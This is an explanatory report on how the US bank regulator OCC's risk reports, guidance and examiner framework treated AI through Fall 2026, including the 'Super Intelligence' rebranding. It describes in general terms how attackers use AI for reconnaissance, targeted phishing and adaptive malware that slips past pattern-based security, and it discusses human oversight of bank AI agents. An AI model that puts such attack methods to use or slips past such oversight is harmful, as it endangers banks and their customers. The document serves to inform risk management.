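*OCC Sees a Resilient Banking System*, in the trade publication GRC Report, reported that banks that fail to invest in new technologies face growing threats to their long-term viability. The OCC's text mostly supports that summary, but the OCC wrote that the risks "may" arise and did not say they were growing. It was also writing about technology in general. The executive summary does not mention AI, and the OCC never said a bank must adopt AI to survive.

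The OCC described the danger as "opportunity costs", the gains a bank gives up by not acting. Suppose one bank takes two weeks to answer a small business that wants a loan, and a competitor with better software answers in a day. The slower bank loses the borrower, but its accounts show no loss because it never made the loan. After some years it may have fewer customers, and more of them may be borrowers its competitors turned down. The risk is plausible but hard to measure, and the OCC gave no figures and no example of a bank harmed this way. A bank can also lose money by adopting a faulty system too early, so the warning is little help in deciding how quickly to adopt AI.

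The OCC gave AI itself one four-sentence paragraph. It wrote that banks of all sizes were exploring AI, and that some were using sophisticated models to improve underwriting, detect fraud in real time and personalize services. Banks had mostly limited generative AI to internal work, such as writing code, summarizing documents and helping call center staff find answers. The OCC ended the paragraph by calling appropriate governance and risk management essential, but it named no particular risk, whereas it had listed seven in Fall 2023.

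The cybersecurity and fraud passages do not mention AI either. The cybersecurity passage covers aging equipment and North Korean technology workers who hide their identities to get jobs at US companies.

### Spring 2026: AI in attackers' hands

The next edition, released on May 7, 2026, was much more specific about cyberattacks (OCC, 2026). Its executive summary mentions AI by name, unlike the summaries in Fall 2023, both 2024 editions and Fall 2025. It covers AI both as a cybersecurity tool and as an innovation that the OCC supports.

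In Fall 2024 the OCC had mentioned AI as one technology attackers were using. It now wrote that AI was "significantly transforming the cyber threat landscape". It said AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and makes their attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. It listed automated reconnaissance, rapid discovery and exploitation of weaknesses, targeted social engineering and adaptive malware.

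An attacker can use these techniques one after another in a single attack. Reconnaissance is the search for a way in, such as finding out which of a bank's systems can be reached from the internet and who works there. A person might spend days on one bank, while an automated system can examine many at once. The attacker can then look for a flaw in the bank's software or use staff names to write a convincing email that appears to come from a colleague. Once inside, adaptive malware changes its code or behavior so that security software looking for known patterns may miss it. AI lowers the barrier to such attacks because someone who could not write these programs may be able to get an AI system to do it.

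Attackers' speed matters because banks take time to repair their systems. Suppose a software vendor announces a flaw and releases a patch, and a bank needs 30 days to test and install it. If attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the bank is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the bank is exposed for 28 days, even though it installs the patch as fast as before.

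The OCC recommended familiar defenses, including prompt patching and multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Prompt patching shortens the time attackers have to exploit a known flaw, and multifactor authentication makes a stolen password less useful. Neither helps much when an attacker finds a flaw the vendor does not yet know about, because there is no patch and the attacker may not need to log in.

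Banks can use AI to search for the same flaws. The OCC wrote that increasingly advanced AI tools for cybersecurity were coming onto the market, and that understanding their benefits and risks "can be important", but it did not name any. American Banker gave the example of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find real software vulnerabilities at machine speed, and said attackers were probably already using equivalent tools against banks. The OCC explained how AI could help attackers but cited no incidents or figures to show how often this had happened at the banks it supervises.

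The topic of AI-enabled fraud returned only briefly, with a statement in the cybersecurity passage that AI can facilitate fraud. The separate fraud passage, which covers impersonation scams by text message and on social media, does not mention AI.

### Limited uses and a shorter list of risks

The Spring 2026 edition has no special topic. It covers AI in a part on innovation, which is no longer under compliance and operational risk. The OCC wrote that it supported responsible innovation as a way to modernize finance and keep banks of all sizes "relevant and competitive". It also supported putting AI into banks' core functions, as long as the banks managed the risk and complied with the law.

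The OCC observed that banks were taking a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI. Banks generally limited the technology to specific uses, with safeguards and a person accountable for the result. Most uses were meant to raise productivity or improve customers' experience. Larger banks were generally further ahead with the newer forms of AI.

The OCC added that banks "may consider expanding" their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". This could be a forecast or a form of permission, and the OCC did not say which decisions it meant. If it meant loan decisions, the change would be large, because mistakes could be harder to correct. An employee can fix a poor summary of a document before anyone relies on it, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may go elsewhere.

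On the risks, the OCC wrote that the industry had "overcome many key risk management challenges" of traditional AI. It did not say which challenges or how it knew. In Fall 2024 it had still been warning about banks that failed to manage the fair lending risk of their models. It then named challenges particular to generative and agentic AI:

| Risks of all types of AI, Fall 2023 | Challenges of generative and agentic AI, Spring 2026 |
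|---|---|
| Lack of explainability | Lack of explainability |
| Reliance on large volumes of data | Data poisoning |
| Privacy | Data privacy |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity threats |
| Bias | Not listed |
| Third-party risk | Not listed |
| Consumer protection | Not listed |
| Not listed | Validation |

The two lists' different scopes could explain the omissions. Bias and dependence on vendors are not unique to generative AI, since older credit-scoring models have them too. The OCC also introduced the 2026 list with "such as", which implies it was incomplete.

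A policy change may have contributed to the omission of bias. In Fall 2025 the OCC repeated that its fair lending examinations no longer covered disparate impact, but it did not connect that change to AI or explain the later list. The AI passages of both editions also omit reputation risk, which the OCC had associated with AI in Fall 2023, again without explanation.

The Spring 2026 passage mentions vendors favorably. The OCC wanted to support community banks (defined in that edition as those with less than $30 billion in assets) that use third-party technology. It was reviewing its guidance and regulations so that AI would be available to all the banks it supervises "rather than only a few". A small bank that cannot build its own AI has to buy it, so the OCC was encouraging these banks to take on more of the third-party risk it had listed in Fall 2023.

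### The gap in the guidance

On April 17, 2026, about three weeks before the edition came out, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC changed the standard for validating models. Their new model risk guidance, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13, leaves out generative and agentic AI. Under the guidance, banks should match their controls to their size and complexity and to the importance of the model.

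The guidance can cover only part of a single process. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious payments and an AI agent to read the alerts and freeze accounts. The guidance applies to the model but not to the agent, even though the agent cuts customers off from their money. For tools outside its scope, the guidance leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management and governance.

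In Spring 2026 the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they had done so by early December 2026. A request would not have filled the gap by itself, since the agencies would only be collecting comments. They had already asked many of the same questions in 2021.

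Critics argue that banks now lack direction on the technology that most needs it. An opinion article in American Banker said the guidance leaves open who governs AI agents. It asked whether a bank could name, without first making a phone call, the individual, rather than the committee, accountable for every agent running in its critical processes.

State attorneys general also objected. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

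The second opinion article in American Banker took the opposing view that banks' existing duties still apply. It said auditors were already tracing data from generative AI tools through credit models into the reserves banks hold against expected loan losses. An error in an excluded tool can therefore end up in a figure the bank must be able to defend.

The same article argued that the old approach to validation would not work for these systems. A bank could test a traditional credit model before using it because the model stayed the same afterwards. But vendors continuously update the most advanced AI models, and employees find unplanned uses for them. Strict validation could also stop a bank from using AI to defend itself, while attackers use AI without that restriction.

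That is a good reason not to apply the 2011 guidance to generative AI unchanged. It also supports part of the critics' case: if testing before use is "nearly impossible", as the article put it, banks need to know what regulators will accept instead. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. A bank could then face questions about a tool that the agencies had left out of their main guidance on models.

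Pape (2026) reported on September 16, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that the umbrella group for state bank regulators had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. The OCC issued a framework for its own examiners seven weeks later, and by then it had stopped using the term "AI".

### "Super Intelligence"

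On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with leading technology executives. The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in reports, websites and other official documents, as far as the law permits.

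In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system that far surpasses human ability. The order uses "super intelligence" (SI) much more broadly. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI incorporates the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. A model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a car loan fits that definition. So when the OCC writes that banks use SI, it may mean software they had long before ChatGPT.

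The order did not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, or rename AI in older documents. Dickey warned in *AI by any other name?* that organizations would have to manage two vocabularies, because state laws and their own policies still use "AI". The order also gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI. A new definition could cover different systems, but until Congress adopts one, "SI" in the Fall 2026 edition and "AI" in earlier ones refer to essentially the same technology.

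The OCC's November framework for examiners cites the order for a definition of SI slightly wider than the statutory one. The OCC wrote that SI also refers to the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of these technologies. That addition is hard to apply because examiners cannot inspect a technology's promise.

### Control according to consequences

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated November 4, introduced the examiner framework eight days before the Fall 2026 edition. The OCC wrote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 already cover other models. The framework therefore partly addresses the criticism of that bulletin.

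The answer is only partial because the framework is for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still have good reason to read it, since Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, said that it gives insight into what examiners may consider.

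The OCC told examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category. SI can create or increase risk in existing categories, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, and banks should manage it there. The Semiannual Risk Perspective has usually covered AI the same way, in paragraphs under its regular headings. The framework also has components on vendors and compliance, so the OCC had not abandoned third-party risk when it omitted the topic from the Spring 2026 list.

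The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. How advanced the technology is matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules and has authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

For example, the simple agent might pay any invoice that matches an order in the bank's records. If a criminal gets into those records and changes a supplier's account number, the agent will send the supplier's next payment to the criminal. The agent has followed its rules, but the bank may not get the money back. If the drafting model invents a fact, the mistake stays in a document, where a reader can delete it.

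The bank could require an employee to approve each payment before the agent sends it, which the framework calls having a human "in the loop". It could instead have an employee watch the agent and be able to stop it, with the human "on the loop". This is faster, but it works only if the employee notices a problem before the money leaves. According to Morrison Foerster, the choice may depend on how many actions the system takes and whether the bank can reverse them.

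The OCC used SI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. This resembles the drafting tool in the OCC's example.

### Fall 2026: the same technology on both sides

The OCC released the Fall 2026 edition on November 12, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026), the OCC wrote that banks of all sizes were continuing to explore SI, which could make them more efficient, improve their internal controls and analysis, and help them customize services. The OCC also warned that advanced SI "amplifies cybersecurity and fraud concerns" when attackers use it.

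In this warning, the OCC names fraud alongside cyberattack as a main concern about AI, as it had done less prominently in Spring 2026. "Amplifies" suggests that the OCC meant known crimes becoming more common or more effective. The deepfake scams it described in Fall 2024 are an example, since they are a new form of an old crime.

Six people familiar with the matter said in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain growing AI risks, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

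At the same time, the OCC was reducing other parts of its supervision. Newsroom America reported that the agency had "continued to reset its risk tolerance" since the previous edition and had made more community banks eligible for examination every 18 months, including those with up to $6 billion in assets. The OCC said the changes would focus supervision on material financial risks and reduce the burden on banks, whose profitability had reached its highest level in more than two decades.

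Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. The OCC could reply that a cyberattack able to cause large losses is a material financial risk, so examiners would still pursue it. The longer interval between examinations is harder to defend with that argument, because a vendor may change an AI system many times in 18 months.
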